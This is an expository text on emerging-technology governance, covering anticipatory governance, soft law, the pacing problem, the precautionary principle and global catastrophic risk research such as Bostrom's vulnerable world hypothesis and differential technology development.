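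Guston adds that the three should work as an ensemble. Suppose a team studying a new medical sensor writes a scenario in which employers demand the data. The team can show it to a panel of workers, who may object less to the sensor than to having no way to switch it off. A social scientist in the laboratory can then ask the engineers about adding a switch before the circuit is built. The concern might never have reached the engineers if the team had used only foresight, and they might never have heard it from the people affected if the team had relied on integration alone.

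Responsible innovation borrowed much from anticipatory governance. Foresight corresponds to responsible innovation's dimension of anticipation, and engagement to inclusion. Integration encourages reflexivity but only partly covers responsiveness, because a social scientist can question the work but has no authority to stop it. Anticipatory governance has no standard equivalent of the stage gate in SPICE. Guston writes that the capacities of anticipatory governance may not be "complete solutions" but can help to turn technology "more toward humane ends".

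### Anticipation and prediction

Forecasters try to predict what will happen, or how probable it is, and can later turn out to be right or wrong. Scenario writers instead look for decisions people can make now that would serve them well in more than one future.

A small invented exercise shows the difference. It is 1990, and a funder of genetic research is worried about health insurance. Two things are uncertain. Genetic tests may predict common diseases well or badly, and the law may or may not let insurers see the results. Combining them gives four futures:

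| | Insurers may see results | Insurers may not see results |
|---|---|---|
| **Tests predict well** | Healthy people with high genetic risk lose cover or pay more | People who know they are at high risk buy more cover, and prices rise for everyone |
| **Tests predict badly** | People lose cover because of a meaningless result | Little changes |

A forecaster would estimate how accurate the tests will become, and the funder would plan for the most likely case. The anticipating team reaches two conclusions without such a prediction. Letting insurers see results does harm whether or not the tests become accurate, which is a reason to restrict access. But a restriction has a drawback if the tests are accurate, so a government might need to require everyone to share the risk.

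In June 2017, Miles Brundage and Lauren Keeler ran a workshop that used the same kind of grid for artificial intelligence (AI). Participants listed ways in which futures with AI might differ, arranged two of these in a two-by-two matrix and sketched the resulting scenarios. Brundage (2019) reports in *Responsible Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the exercise separated questions people had been treating as one and raised issues policy analysts had neglected. Participants also told him it had made them think about different futures. This is evidence that the method produces ideas, but it comes from one of the organisers, and participants' opinions of the workshop cannot show whether it improved anyone's later decisions.

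Anticipation still relies partly on judgements of probability. A team has time for only a few scenarios and usually discards those it finds implausible. It may therefore discard an unlikely catastrophe, even one that would matter more than all the scenarios it keeps. Critics have the opposite worry, that scenarios lead people to treat speculative futures as real.

### Social scientists in the laboratory

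Researchers have tested integration more directly than the other capacities. In 2006 Erik Fisher, Roop Mahajan and Carl Mitcham introduced the term "midstream modulation". The midstream is the research and development stage, which comes after governments and funders decide what research to support (upstream) and before regulators and consumers deal with the products (downstream). Scientists at this stage make many small decisions about materials, equipment and methods, and modulation means adjusting those decisions as they come up.

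Fisher developed the method behind socio-technical integration research while working in an engineering laboratory at the University of Colorado. A scholar visiting a laboratory regularly asks its researchers the same questions about their decisions: what prompted the decision, what considerations bear on it, what the alternatives are, and what might result from each. At first the scholar only records how the researchers already take social concerns into account, often without noticing that they do. The questions then make the researchers more aware of this, and in some cases they deliberately change what they do.

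The largest test was the Socio-Technical Integration Research project, which began in 2009 with money from the US National Science Foundation. The plan was for ten doctoral students to carry out 20 laboratory studies in North America, Europe and Asia, each visiting two laboratories, normally for about 12 weeks. The studies reported changes in experimental design, choice of materials and how researchers handled safety and waste. Researchers often said that the conversations had also helped their scientific work, which is important because the method relies on busy people giving up their time.

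These results show that a visitor can influence laboratory decisions without stopping the work, but not how large the effect is. Nobody chose at random which laboratories received a visitor, so some of the changes might have happened anyway. Laboratories also had to agree to take part, which probably favoured those already open to the idea. The person who asked the questions usually recorded the answers too, and had a professional interest in finding a change. Random assignment among willing laboratories, with an outsider judging the results, would have been a much stronger test.

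The reported changes were also mostly about how to do the research rather than whether to do it. A scientist can switch to a safer solvent without asking anyone, but she may lose a grant or a doctorate if she gives up a project. Small changes like the first are valuable for ordinary laboratory hazards. For research whose results could cause a catastrophe, a method that relies on friendly conversation would need to be backed by someone with the power to refuse permission.

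### The OECD's framework

The most prominent official version of anticipatory governance is the OECD's framework of 2024, which has five elements:

1. Guiding values, which governments and innovators should consider from the setting of research agendas onwards.
2. Strategic intelligence, meaning foresight, technology assessment and "horizon scanning" for early signs of important technologies.
3. Engagement with the public and with interested groups.
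4. Agile regulation, which includes trials under a regulator's supervision and non-binding standards.
5. International cooperation.

The OECD keeps foresight and engagement from Guston's version. It keeps integration mainly as advice to encourage interdisciplinary research, and adds regulation and diplomacy, which suit an organisation of governments. The OECD expects users to adapt the elements to a technology's stage. For example, the risks of quantum computing are still fairly speculative. Industrial use of synthetic biology, however, has begun, and existing safety rules cover parts of it, so governments may mostly need to fill gaps there.

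Ministers welcomed the framework at an OECD meeting in Paris in April 2024. Science|Business, which reported on the meeting, called the framework "rather high-level and abstract" and noted that China, which is not an OECD member, had not endorsed it. China's absence is a serious limitation for governing technologies whose dangers cross borders. The OECD recommends starting from "values shared by liberal democracies", which makes agreement easier among its members but probably harder with some other countries that develop these technologies.

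Most of the recorded uses so far are the OECD's own. Its *Neurotechnology Toolkit* (2024) organises 13 goals under the five elements, and its *Steering AI's future* (2025) sorts existing AI initiatives in the same way. Its *Anticipatory governance of emerging technologies* describes TArGET Health, a tool the OECD built with the World Health Organization to help officials assess new health technologies. The OECD also reports early uptake in the European Commission's research policy. Sorting existing policies under the five elements can reveal gaps, but it is not evidence that a government decided anything differently.

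The best evidence about practice comes from an OECD paper on synthetic biology published in May 2026. OECD staff reviewed national policies and found activity under all five elements, including ethics advisory bodies, foresight exercises and trials of new regulatory approaches, but they call implementation "uneven". Many governments have put the principles into their strategies without fully building them into funding rules or regulation. They often hold one-off public consultations, and their foresight work is scattered across different bodies. Regulators still struggle with products that fall between their mandates or under several at once.

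## Emerging-technology governance through regulation, soft law and precaution

Emerging-technology governance covers decisions such as which of two regulators should deal with a product that neither clearly covers, or whether to create a third. If a company wants to deliver parcels by drone, a scholar of responsible innovation would ask the engineers why they are building the drones, whom they have consulted and what they would change as a result. A governance scholar would ask which rules apply once the drones fly over people's houses. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration is responsible for aircraft safety but not for protecting people from cameras over their gardens, so another body would have to make and enforce a rule about that. The rule would bind all the engineers, including those with no interest in deliberating about their work.

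### The pacing problem

The best-known idea in the field is the pacing problem, the claim that technology changes faster than the law. In *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011), Gary Marchant, a lawyer at Arizona State University, gathers evidence that computing power, DNA sequencing and several other capabilities had grown exponentially, while legislatures, regulators and courts had become slower. Some technologies therefore have outdated rules and others have none.

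One of his examples is American air pollution law. Congress tied certain requirements to the ozone standard of the day and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute told the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Those requirements would stop making sense once the agency did so. Courts can be slow too. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who feared it could destroy the Earth, took their case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court refused to delay the experiment while it considered the case, and a spokesperson said a full decision could take several years.

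The pacing problem, that law changes more slowly than technology, is distinct from the control dilemma, that a technology's harms are hard to foresee while it is still easy to change. A parliament that could pass laws overnight would have no pacing problem, but in 1905 it still could not have foreseen that cars would cause smog.

In his introduction to the book, Andrew Askland rejects the idea that the law could wait until a technology is nearly ready for sale. Lawyers would then have to learn about the technology in a hurry, which could delay a good product, and its makers might already have settled on a design.

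Critics object that lawmakers are often not trying to keep up with technology. Sheila Jasanoff, who founded Harvard's programme in science and technology studies, rejects the idea that law inevitably lags behind science, according to a University of Oxford blog post (2026). A chapter on digital platforms in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2022) argues that law is seldom absent from a technology industry, because companies and their opponents are already fighting over which rules should govern it. People who describe the problem as missing law tend to skip the question of whether a platform built to exploit its drivers should exist at all.

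Marchant's own experience gives the critics some support. In the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls some people insisting 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. The United States still had no statute specific to it. He offers this as an example of how long legislation can take, but Congress can act within months when enough of its members want to. Fifteen years of inaction looks more like a decision that existing laws were enough, or that a new one wasn't worth the political effort. The ozone case is better evidence of a pacing problem, since a quicker way to amend the statute would have solved it.

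Delay can also be sensible. Technology Liberation Front's *Three Short Responses to the Pacing Problem* (2018), a post on a blog that opposes most technology regulation, compares regulation to an investment that a firm can make now or delay until it knows more. Suppose a rule would cost society £10 million a year, and officials see a one in five chance that a technology does £30 million of harm a year. The expected harm from waiting a year is £6 million, less than the rule would cost, and by then officials may know whether they need it. But if the possible harm were £1 billion and permanent, the expected harm from waiting would be £200 million. The case for delay therefore depends on the harm being small at first and on a later rule being able to stop it.

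Some writers think legislators should usually wait before regulating new technologies. A Lawfare article on AI companions argues that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by acting late. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the long-standing general rules of the common law can already deal with today's technologies, and that special statutes tend to protect established firms. Both arguments are persuasive for harms that courts can remedy afterwards.

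### Statutes, adaptive rules, sandboxes, liability and standards

A statute is the most powerful instrument. A legislature could ban drones from flying low over houses and fine anyone who disobeyed, and voters could remove legislators who got it wrong. But legislators write statutes with current technology in mind and may take years to amend them.

Adaptive regulation is an attempt to build later changes into the rules. Marchant suggests several ways to do it:

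- A **sunset clause** ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it.
- A **mandatory review** makes officials re-examine a programme at fixed intervals.
- **Adaptive management** means that officials use feedback on how a rule is working to revise it.
- **Principles-based regulation** sets a general duty in place of detailed instructions.

A duty on drone operators not to intrude unreasonably on people at home would outlast any rule about particular cameras, but operators would have to guess what a court would call unreasonable. Sunset clauses have a more serious drawback, because the protection lapses if the legislature is deadlocked on the expiry date. That would be dangerous for a rule meant to prevent a catastrophe.

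In a regulatory sandbox, a regulator lets a firm try a product on a limited scale under supervision, sometimes with certain rules relaxed. Britain's financial regulator opened a well-known one in 2016. For example, a drone company might fly over one town for six months while officials count crashes and complaints. Such a trial directly addresses the control dilemma, but it works only if any harm stays within the trial, as it would with a faulty drone but might not with an engineered virus.

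Under liability law, a company pays for the harm it causes. A regulator doesn't have to foresee the harm, because the prospect of being sued gives the company a reason to look for it. This incentive weakens once the possible damages exceed what the company owns. A firm worth £10 million can lose no more from a £10 billion disaster than from a £10 million one, so it has little extra financial reason to guard against the larger one. Courts might also stop functioning after a large enough catastrophe, leaving victims unable to sue.

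In *Existential threats beyond the bomb* (2023), Seifert, Iftekhar and Duforest propose scaling developers' liability to their size and revenue, so that start-ups could innovate without facing ruinous costs. This could work badly for the technologies they fear most. They warn that benchtop machines for making DNA may one day let small groups engineer pathogens, and a small firm with such a machine would face the lowest liability even though it could do as much harm as a large one. Their other proposal, an international licensing regime for innovations too risky for open experimentation, suits that danger better because officials can refuse a licence before any harm occurs.

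Standards are technical or managerial specifications, usually drawn up by experts from industry and other interested groups. ISO 42001, for example, is an international standard for how an organisation manages its use of AI. *Bridging soft and hard law in AI governance*, from the British Institute of International and Comparative Law (BIICL), describes such voluntary measures as a "living laboratory" in which people can try out rules before making them law. Companies have their own reasons to follow some standards, especially if their products have to work with other companies' products, but much less reason to follow a safety standard that only adds to their costs.

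### Soft law and its record

Soft law includes standards without legal force, codes of conduct, guidelines, certification schemes and pledges. Anybody can write it, change it quickly and apply it across borders. It suits a technology that lawmakers don't yet understand, and it is often the only option internationally. Its weakness is that no government can directly enforce it.

The largest survey of soft law for AI comes from Arizona State University. In Brookings' *How soft law is used in AI governance*, Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez and Marchant report that the team found 634 programmes published between 2001 and 2019 and coded each on up to 107 variables and themes. About 90% dated from 2017 to 2019. Governments had created 36% of the 634, so soft law includes government programmes as well as industry self-regulation.

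Only about 30% of the programmes publicly mentioned any mechanism for enforcing or implementing them. The true share may be higher, since some organisations could have had mechanisms they didn't publish. But the definition of a mechanism was also generous. *Soft law 2.0*, which is based on the same database, lists staff training, an internal committee and a budget alongside checks by an independent third party, so a company could count as having a mechanism without any outside scrutiny. The survey didn't measure whether anyone followed the programmes, and it ends before AI developers began to publish frontier safety frameworks.

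Most of the 634 programmes were fairly undemanding. More than half were recommendations or strategies, a quarter were sets of principles, and only 12 were voluntary moratoriums or bans.

Gutierrez, Marchant and Michael (2021) disclose that the Charles Koch Foundation, which generally favours light regulation, funded the university's wider project on AI soft law. That is a reason to be cautious about the project's enthusiasm for soft law, but less of a reason to doubt the 30% figure, because that figure is awkward for supporters of soft law.

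Soft law sometimes changes behaviour. Marchant's best example is stem cell research, where scientists must show that they followed agreed standards before they can publish in a leading journal. No government is involved, but scientists who can't publish may struggle to build a career. Funders and insurers can impose similar conditions. Courts can also hold a company liable for damage if it ignored well-established industry principles, which gradually gives soft law legal force.

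Companies also adopt soft law to avoid stricter rules. Video game publishers, for example, created their own age ratings to keep the government from regulating them. The pacing problem weakens this incentive, because a company that believes legislators are too slow to act has less reason to regulate itself. Soft law may therefore be weakest where its advocates say it is most needed. Marchant concedes that it is harder to get companies to follow guidelines that would reduce their profits, and a guideline against catastrophe could well require a company to give up its most profitable product.

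### Governance coordinating committees

A technology can also attract too many soft-law programmes. Nanotechnology had more than a dozen, with little to connect them. In *Coordinating Technology Governance* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2015), Marchant and the ethicist Wendell Wallach proposed giving each emerging technology a governance coordinating committee to act as its "issue manager". The committee would track every law, code and standard that applied to the technology and look for gaps and contradictions. It would also bring the interested groups together and give journalists and the public a reliable source of information.

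When the committee found a gap, it would first look for a solution in soft law and recommend legislation only if that was impossible or insufficient. With drones, for example, it might notice that nobody was dealing with surveillance and ask industry and privacy campaigners to agree on a code. It couldn't order anyone to follow the code, but it could warn the companies that it would otherwise propose a law, which they would probably like less.

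Marchant and Wallach wanted a widely respected person to lead each committee, perhaps a retired leader from industry, government, the military or academia. A steering group would include government, companies, campaigning organisations, natural and social scientists, and ordinary citizens. They left open whether the committees should be public or private.

The closest precedent was the International Council on Nanotechnology, which held meetings on health and environmental risks and ran an online guide to handling nanomaterials safely. Its income came mainly from companies that paid $50,000 a year for membership, which made some campaigning groups reluctant to join. It had closed by 2015. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology and the Project on Emerging Nanotechnologies did some of the same work, but each lasted only about six years.

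No committee of the kind they described existed when they wrote, and none appears to have operated at full scale since. The US National Academy of Medicine later set up a committee to anticipate the social effects of new technologies, and a contributor to *Making Space for Technology Governance*, in Issues in Science and Technology, helped to advise it. That committee has a related aim but belongs to a single academy and deals with health and medicine.

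Money is part of the explanation, because industry funding damages a committee's credibility, and governments and foundations can withdraw theirs. Marchant and Wallach also acknowledge that a committee would need influence before companies and legislators took it seriously, but could gain that influence only once they did. They suggested starting with a pilot for AI or synthetic biology before opinions hardened, though for AI, at least, opinions have since hardened.

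### The precautionary principle

These instruments all leave open what to do while nobody knows how dangerous a technology is. The precautionary principle is one answer, and it comes in several versions.

In its weak form, the precautionary principle says that uncertainty is no excuse for inaction. Governments adopted a version of this in the Rio Declaration of 1992, agreeing that where there are threats of serious or irreversible environmental damage, they would not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to put off cost-effective measures. In its strong form, the principle forbids a potentially dangerous activity until somebody has shown that it is safe.

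Stratospheric geoengineering, the technology behind the SPICE project, is a hard test for both. *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies* (Baum 2014) describes how it could lead to catastrophe whether or not anyone uses it. The reflective particles fall out of the stratosphere within years, so people would have to keep replacing them. If a war or pandemic stopped the flights that do this, temperatures would rise rapidly towards where they would have been without the particles, and a population already in crisis would have to cope with the warming as well. Baum thinks this "double catastrophe" could even cause human extinction.

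Doing without geoengineering also has dangers. Sweating no longer cools people when the "wet bulb" temperature, which combines heat and humidity, exceeds 35°C. In some warming scenarios, much of the world's land would sometimes pass that limit, and anyone there without air conditioning would die. Baum suggests that civilisation might be hard to sustain in the warmer regions or even worldwide.

Under the weak principle, a government that used geoengineering couldn't refuse to protect the flights from interruption just because nobody had proved that a war would stop them. But the principle doesn't settle whether to begin, because uncertainty is no excuse for ignoring either the danger of an abrupt halt or the danger of extreme warming, and geoengineering may be the cost-effective measure against extreme warming.

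The strong precautionary principle forbids geoengineering because nobody can show that it is safe. Its safety depends on whether there will be a war or pandemic decades from now. But nobody can show that going without geoengineering is safe either. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long argued that the strong principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing.

A defender could reply that the burden of proof should fall only on people who want to do something new. That would remove the contradiction from the principle, but it would ignore the danger of not acting. It is also an odd rule for this case, because the activity causing the warming would itself have failed the test.

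The strong form works much better when people lose little by going without a technology. Baum's example is sending powerful radio messages to possible alien civilisations, as astronomers did from the Arecibo telescope in 1974. Nobody knows how aliens would respond, and humanity would lose little by waiting until it understood the risk better.

Deciding whether to use geoengineering seems to require comparing its dangers with those of warming. Baum likens the choice to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars, which a healthy person would refuse but a dying person who needed the money for treatment might not. The right decision could therefore change with the outlook for warming. A government could still take precautions by first looking for safer ways to get the same benefit, such as cutting emissions. If it did use sunlight-reflecting particles, it could start with a small amount so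 that a halt would cause less sudden warming.

### Permissionless innovation and existential risk

Adam Thierer, of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defends the opposite default, which he calls permissionless innovation. Under it, people are generally free to develop new technologies without first asking a regulator. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, Thierer (2023) argues that refusing permission has hidden harms, including higher prices and products that nobody gets to use, and that it stops people from learning by trial and error. He accepts that precaution may be needed for particular uses of AI that pose serious risks, such as pervasive automated policing with facial recognition.

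Thierer's argument from trial and error works for parcel drones, since a company can study a crash and build a better drone. Existential risk is the hardest case for him because nobody would be left to learn from the error. Beckstead and Ord agree in *Managing existential risks from Emerging Technologies* that technology has done far more good than harm so far, which Thierer could cite in his defence. But they add that the most important risks may not have appeared yet, in which case that record is little evidence about them.

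He responds first that the term "existential risk" should refer only to threats to humanity's survival, and that people who apply it to social media are inflating a lesser threat. He is right about social media, but a narrow definition doesn't show that every other risk can safely be left to permissionless innovation. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's population would not threaten human survival, yet societies could hardly treat it as an ordinary mistake to learn from.

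He also argues that global bans are futile, because no major power will give up a capability while its rivals pursue it. This argument is most convincing for weapons and military advantage, and weaker for accidents. If ten laboratories each have a 1% chance a year of releasing a catastrophic virus, the chance of at least one release is about 9.6% a year. If half the laboratories stop, it falls to about 4.9%. Restraint by a few countries would therefore still be worthwhile, unless the work moved elsewhere.

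Thierer's other main argument is that restrictions can create existential risks of their own. They could deprive people of technologies that would protect them, or lead to war if one country tried to enforce a ban on another. He mentions a proposal that governments should be willing to bomb data centres to stop dangerous AI. The geoengineering case shows that he is right to count the risks of going without a technology, but it doesn't support a general presumption in favour of building one, because the risks of building it also count.

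He was more willing to accept binding rules in the past. In a 2020 post on the Technology Liberation Front, he wrote that soft law "simply will not cut it" for some threats, and that "hard law solutions will still be needed" where an existential threat is severe and probable enough. In the 2023 study, he says that soft law "may be the only" option even where more precaution might be warranted. The two views are consistent if he thinks binding rules are necessary but countries won't agree to them, though soft law would then have to deal with the threats he had said it was inadequate for.

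## Research on global catastrophic risk

Beckstead and Ord object to arguments like Thierer's because technology's good record is poor evidence about its worst dangers, and much of this field's thinking about governance starts from that objection. They put figures on the record in a 2014 chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser. Over 150 years, average UK income rose more than sevenfold in real terms and life expectancy doubled to about 80, with technology responsible for much of the improvement. These gains are net of the harm done by industrial accidents and pollution.

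### Why a good record is weak evidence

Regulators can learn from a long record of small accidents how often such accidents happen, but they can learn very little from it about rare disasters. If the chance of a nuclear catastrophe were, hypothetically, 1 in 200 every year, the world would still have about a two-thirds chance (0.995<sup>80</sup>) of getting through the first 80 years without one, even though the risk over a full century would be almost 40%. A record that counts only catastrophes also leaves out near misses. President Kennedy later put the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even", but 1962 counts as a year without nuclear war.

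A new technology can also remove a natural limit on an older danger. A virus that spread easily and killed nearly everyone it infected would run out of hosts, so natural selection limits how destructive natural diseases become. An engineer could bypass that limit, so past epidemics don't show how bad an engineered one could be. Beckstead and Ord add that technology's good safety record may be partly due to good governance, which makes the record a weak argument for governing less.

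Their requests to policymakers were fairly modest. They asked governments to include existential risks in their horizon scanning, foresight programmes and risk assessments, support research on policy, and prepare responses while the threats are still speculative. For engineered pathogens, they also wanted intelligence services to watch for misuse and regulators to be able to adapt. They limited the effort to risks with a "sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility", but didn't specify how plausible a risk had to be.

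Researchers who study global catastrophic risk expected governments to do too little to reduce it. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so if it paid for a measure that protected everyone alive, more than 99% of the benefit would go to other countries. Future generations would also benefit, but they can't vote. Regulated industries would notice the costs immediately, while nobody could point to a catastrophe that the measure had prevented.

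### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks whether some future invention could be too dangerous for the world as it is now governed. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey ones are mixed blessings, and a black one would by default destroy the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided a black ball through luck rather than care. Atomic bombs, for example, turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. If a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough, anyone who wanted to could have destroyed a city.

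His argument has three premises:

1. Technological development continues, and people cannot un-invent what they have invented.
2. Development eventually produces capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself.
3. The world does not change enough.

According to Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, continued technological development will eventually produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, preventive policing and global governance are limited and people's motives vary widely. Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a drop of more than 50% in global economic output that lasts over a decade. The hypothesis therefore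 includes catastrophes from which humanity could recover.

He calls the present state of the world the "semi-anarchic default condition", and it has three features. States cannot reliably stop a small group from doing something that almost everyone opposes. Countries have no dependable way to solve shared problems, especially when their security is at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom describes four ways in which a technology could turn this condition into a catastrophe:

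| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery |
| 2a | Powerful actors have strong reasons to cause it | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer |
| 2b | Huge numbers of people each do slight damage, which adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C |
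| 0 | People use a technology in good faith, unaware of a hidden danger | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Experts do make large mistakes about new physics, which is a reason to take Type 0 seriously even though it may sound the most far-fetched. Before the American Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, scientists calculated a yield of 4 to 8 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would contribute nothing.

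Bostrom considers four ways to make a vulnerable world safe. He thinks two of them, restricting technological development and making people's motives less varied, hold limited promise. A hypothetical example shows the difficulty with changing motives. If 1% of 8 billion people could make a civilisation-ending virus, and one in 10 million of those people wanted to, there would be eight willing attackers. A programme that reformed three-quarters of them would still leave two, either of whom could cause the catastrophe alone.

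The other two remedies are extremely effective preventive policing and effective global governance. He writes that full protection against Type 1 technologies would require "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance", which might have to be in place before anyone invented the technology. He also lists partial measures, such as background checks in some biology laboratories and limiting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

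This argument is not a recommendation to build a surveillance state now. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. The hypothesis is also very hard to test, because the next invention could be a black ball however many harmless ones came before it. A government would therefore have to weigh the drawbacks of surveillance, which are certain, against a danger it could neither confirm nor rule out.

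### Information hazards

An information hazard is a risk that arises from spreading true information. Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, give the example of a method for synthesising a highly infectious and dangerous pathogen. A scientist could publish such a method in good faith, and someone else could use it to make the pathogen.

Keeping a dangerous idea secret is difficult, as Bostrom shows with the example of Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 and asked colleagues not to publish work on the subject. Bostrom imagines Szilard in a world where nuclear bombs are easy to make. If Szilard gives no reason for his request, few will listen, but if he explains it, he spreads the dangerous idea. A government that banned nuclear physics would have the same problem. It couldn't tell the public why, and some of the banned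 physicists would eventually guess the reason.

Nathan and Hyams note that some scholars treat these hazards as an economic externality, a cost of research that nobody in the market has to pay. Those scholars would tax or limit certain kinds of research to make researchers take the cost into account. But to set the tax, officials would need to know roughly how dangerous a result would be before anyone obtained it.

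### Differential technology development

The world is no longer vulnerable to a dangerous technology once people invent an affordable defence against it, so it matters which comes first. Bostrom used this reasoning in 2002 when he proposed differential technological development, which means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones.

Suppose cheap desktop machines that can make the DNA of a deadly virus would arrive in 2035, and vaccines that companies can design and produce within weeks would arrive in 2040. The world would be exposed for five years. If governments used licensing to delay the machines by three years and extra funding to bring the vaccines forward by two, both would arrive in 2038, without a permanent ban on anything.

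*Differential technology development* (2022) presents the idea as a principle of responsible innovation. That field had mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, but this principle covers a portfolio of technologies and how they affect each other. The paper names three kinds of risk-reducing technology: defensive technologies, safety technologies and low-risk substitutes. Its model is climate policy, in which governments have favoured low-emission technologies over more polluting ones.

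The method requires people to foresee what technologies will do and to influence when they arrive. The paper concludes that both are sometimes possible. But the same research can produce both the danger and the defence. Two years after the Australian mousepox accident, another team found a way to raise the virus's fatality rate to 100%, and also found therapies that protected mice from it. A funder could hardly have sped up the work on therapies while slowing the work on lethality.

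### Determinism, expected value and democracy

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) think that human extinction deserves study but object to the approach that has dominated the field, which they call techno-utopian. Its followers believe that an advanced civilisation could contain enormous numbers of very happy people, and that failing to reach that future would be an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp argue that a billion years of fair and sustainable life without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's original definition.

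Cremer and Kemp criticise differential development for technological determinism, the assumption that a technology will arrive whatever anyone decides. They argue that this assumption leads scholars to neglect bans. They also doubt that governments supposedly unable to ban a technology could do the harder job of speeding some up and slowing others down, in the right order and years in advance. As an example of restraint, they cite the 1976 convention against hostile weather modification, which governments agreed after the United States had tried to lengthen the monsoon during the Vietnam War to disrupt its enemy's supplies. The convention seems to have curtailed further research.

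Part of the charge rests on a misreading. Cremer and Kemp write that Bostrom considers it "hardly realistic" to discontinue certain technologies, but he used those words about stopping all technological development. In *Risk-sensitive innovation*, a peer-reviewed paper that renames differential development, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2024) also write that it may help to "delay or halt" a dangerous technology. The 2022 abstract mentioned only delay. Still, Cremer and Kemp are right that a ban is sometimes simpler, and the field should have to show why one wouldn't work. Weather modification is probably an easy case for a ban, since an army that gives it up loses much less than one that gives up nuclear weapons.

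Second, they object to using expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability. They cite a low estimate of 10<sup>16</sup> future people if humanity never leaves Earth. On that figure, reducing the risk of extinction by one in a million would save 10<sup>16</sup> × 10<sup>−6</sup>, or ten billion, lives in expectation. That is more than the number of people alive today, so the calculation would favour this reduction over saving a billion living people for certain. Nobody can measure a one-in-a-million change in the risk of extinction, so the result depends on a guess. It also depends on the disputed view that possible people count as much as living ones.

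The case for governing these risks doesn't depend on such numbers. A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people now alive amounts to 8 million expected deaths. If the true probability were a tenth of that, the 800,000 expected deaths would still justify a serious effort. Cremer and Kemp themselves suggest a simple plausibility threshold to keep the field from working on fictional threats, close to what Beckstead and Ord had proposed. Under both proposals, someone still has to decide where to set the threshold.

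Cremer and Kemp think a small group should not make that decision. Most of the field's researchers work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, and billionaires provide much of its money. Cremer and Kemp fear that governments will use the threat of extinction to justify emergency powers, as American governments used the nuclear threat to justify secrecy and to let the president alone order a launch. They are particularly alarmed by Bostrom's "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that everyone would have to wear so that officials could watch for dangerous behaviour. They want citizens' assemblies to deliberate on the field's policy recommendations and ordinary citizens to approve them first. They argue that diverse groups make better judgements and that voters are unlikely to tolerate policies that could kill many of them.

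Cremer and Kemp overstate Bostrom's position when they call surveillance his "preferred solution". Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, notes that Bostrom describes many of its drawbacks and concedes that it may not be "desirable all things considered". But an aspiring autocrat could easily leave out those reservations, so the worry about misuse remains. Public deliberation also has limits, since an assembly in one country leaves out foreigners and future generations and cannot openly discuss an information hazard. But a few experts in Oxford don't represent those groups either, and most questions about how much risk to accept involve no secrets.

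### Research culture

Sundaram argues that people who study existential risk think about governance too narrowly, tending to imagine either strict top-down control or scientists left to do as they please. She says the field has neglected how scientists' training, professional norms and colleagues also influence a technology's development.

One of Sundaram's examples is do-it-yourself biology, in which people experiment outside universities and companies. She found that many community laboratories interview applicants, require members to work with a partner or group, and make them accept a code of ethics, whereas writers on catastrophic risk often picture a lone amateur making a virus in a garage. Members have a strong incentive to behave well because an accident would damage the whole community's reputation. These laboratories must also obey national safety laws, so their culture supplements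 regulation.

Sundaram would like universities to teach science students about existential risk and to support those who raise concerns. A doctoral student usually depends on a supervisor for money, equipment and a research topic, and may face serious consequences for questioning the project. She also wants a wider range of working scientists at meetings on the treaty against biological weapons, where the same few experts tend to appear each year.

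The difficulty is Bostrom's Type 1 vulnerability, in which one person could cause a catastrophe. A culture that influenced nearly everyone would not be enough to prevent this, because a dangerous applicant turned away by a laboratory can still work alone, and Sundaram accepts that some people work alone. Such a culture would help much more with accidents and with misuse inside institutions, because a colleague in the same laboratory will often notice a problem before any inspector does.

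### What policymakers said

In late 2019 and 2020, Nathan and Hyams interviewed 16 people involved in governing AI and biotechnology about how they saw global catastrophic risk. Each interview lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. The group included civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, as well as people from civil society and companies. The researchers began with trusted contacts, who led them to others. This gave them access to some very senior officials but may also have favoured people already interested in the subject. Nathan and Hyams don't claim the answers represent policymakers in general.

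They grouped the interview responses into four themes. The first was scepticism, as interviewees working on different technologies thought existing arrangements were inadequate and expected governments to act only after a disaster. In late 2019 a senior adviser predicted that countries would take pandemic preparedness seriously only once something had happened. In early 2020 a UN official working on health security said that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late".

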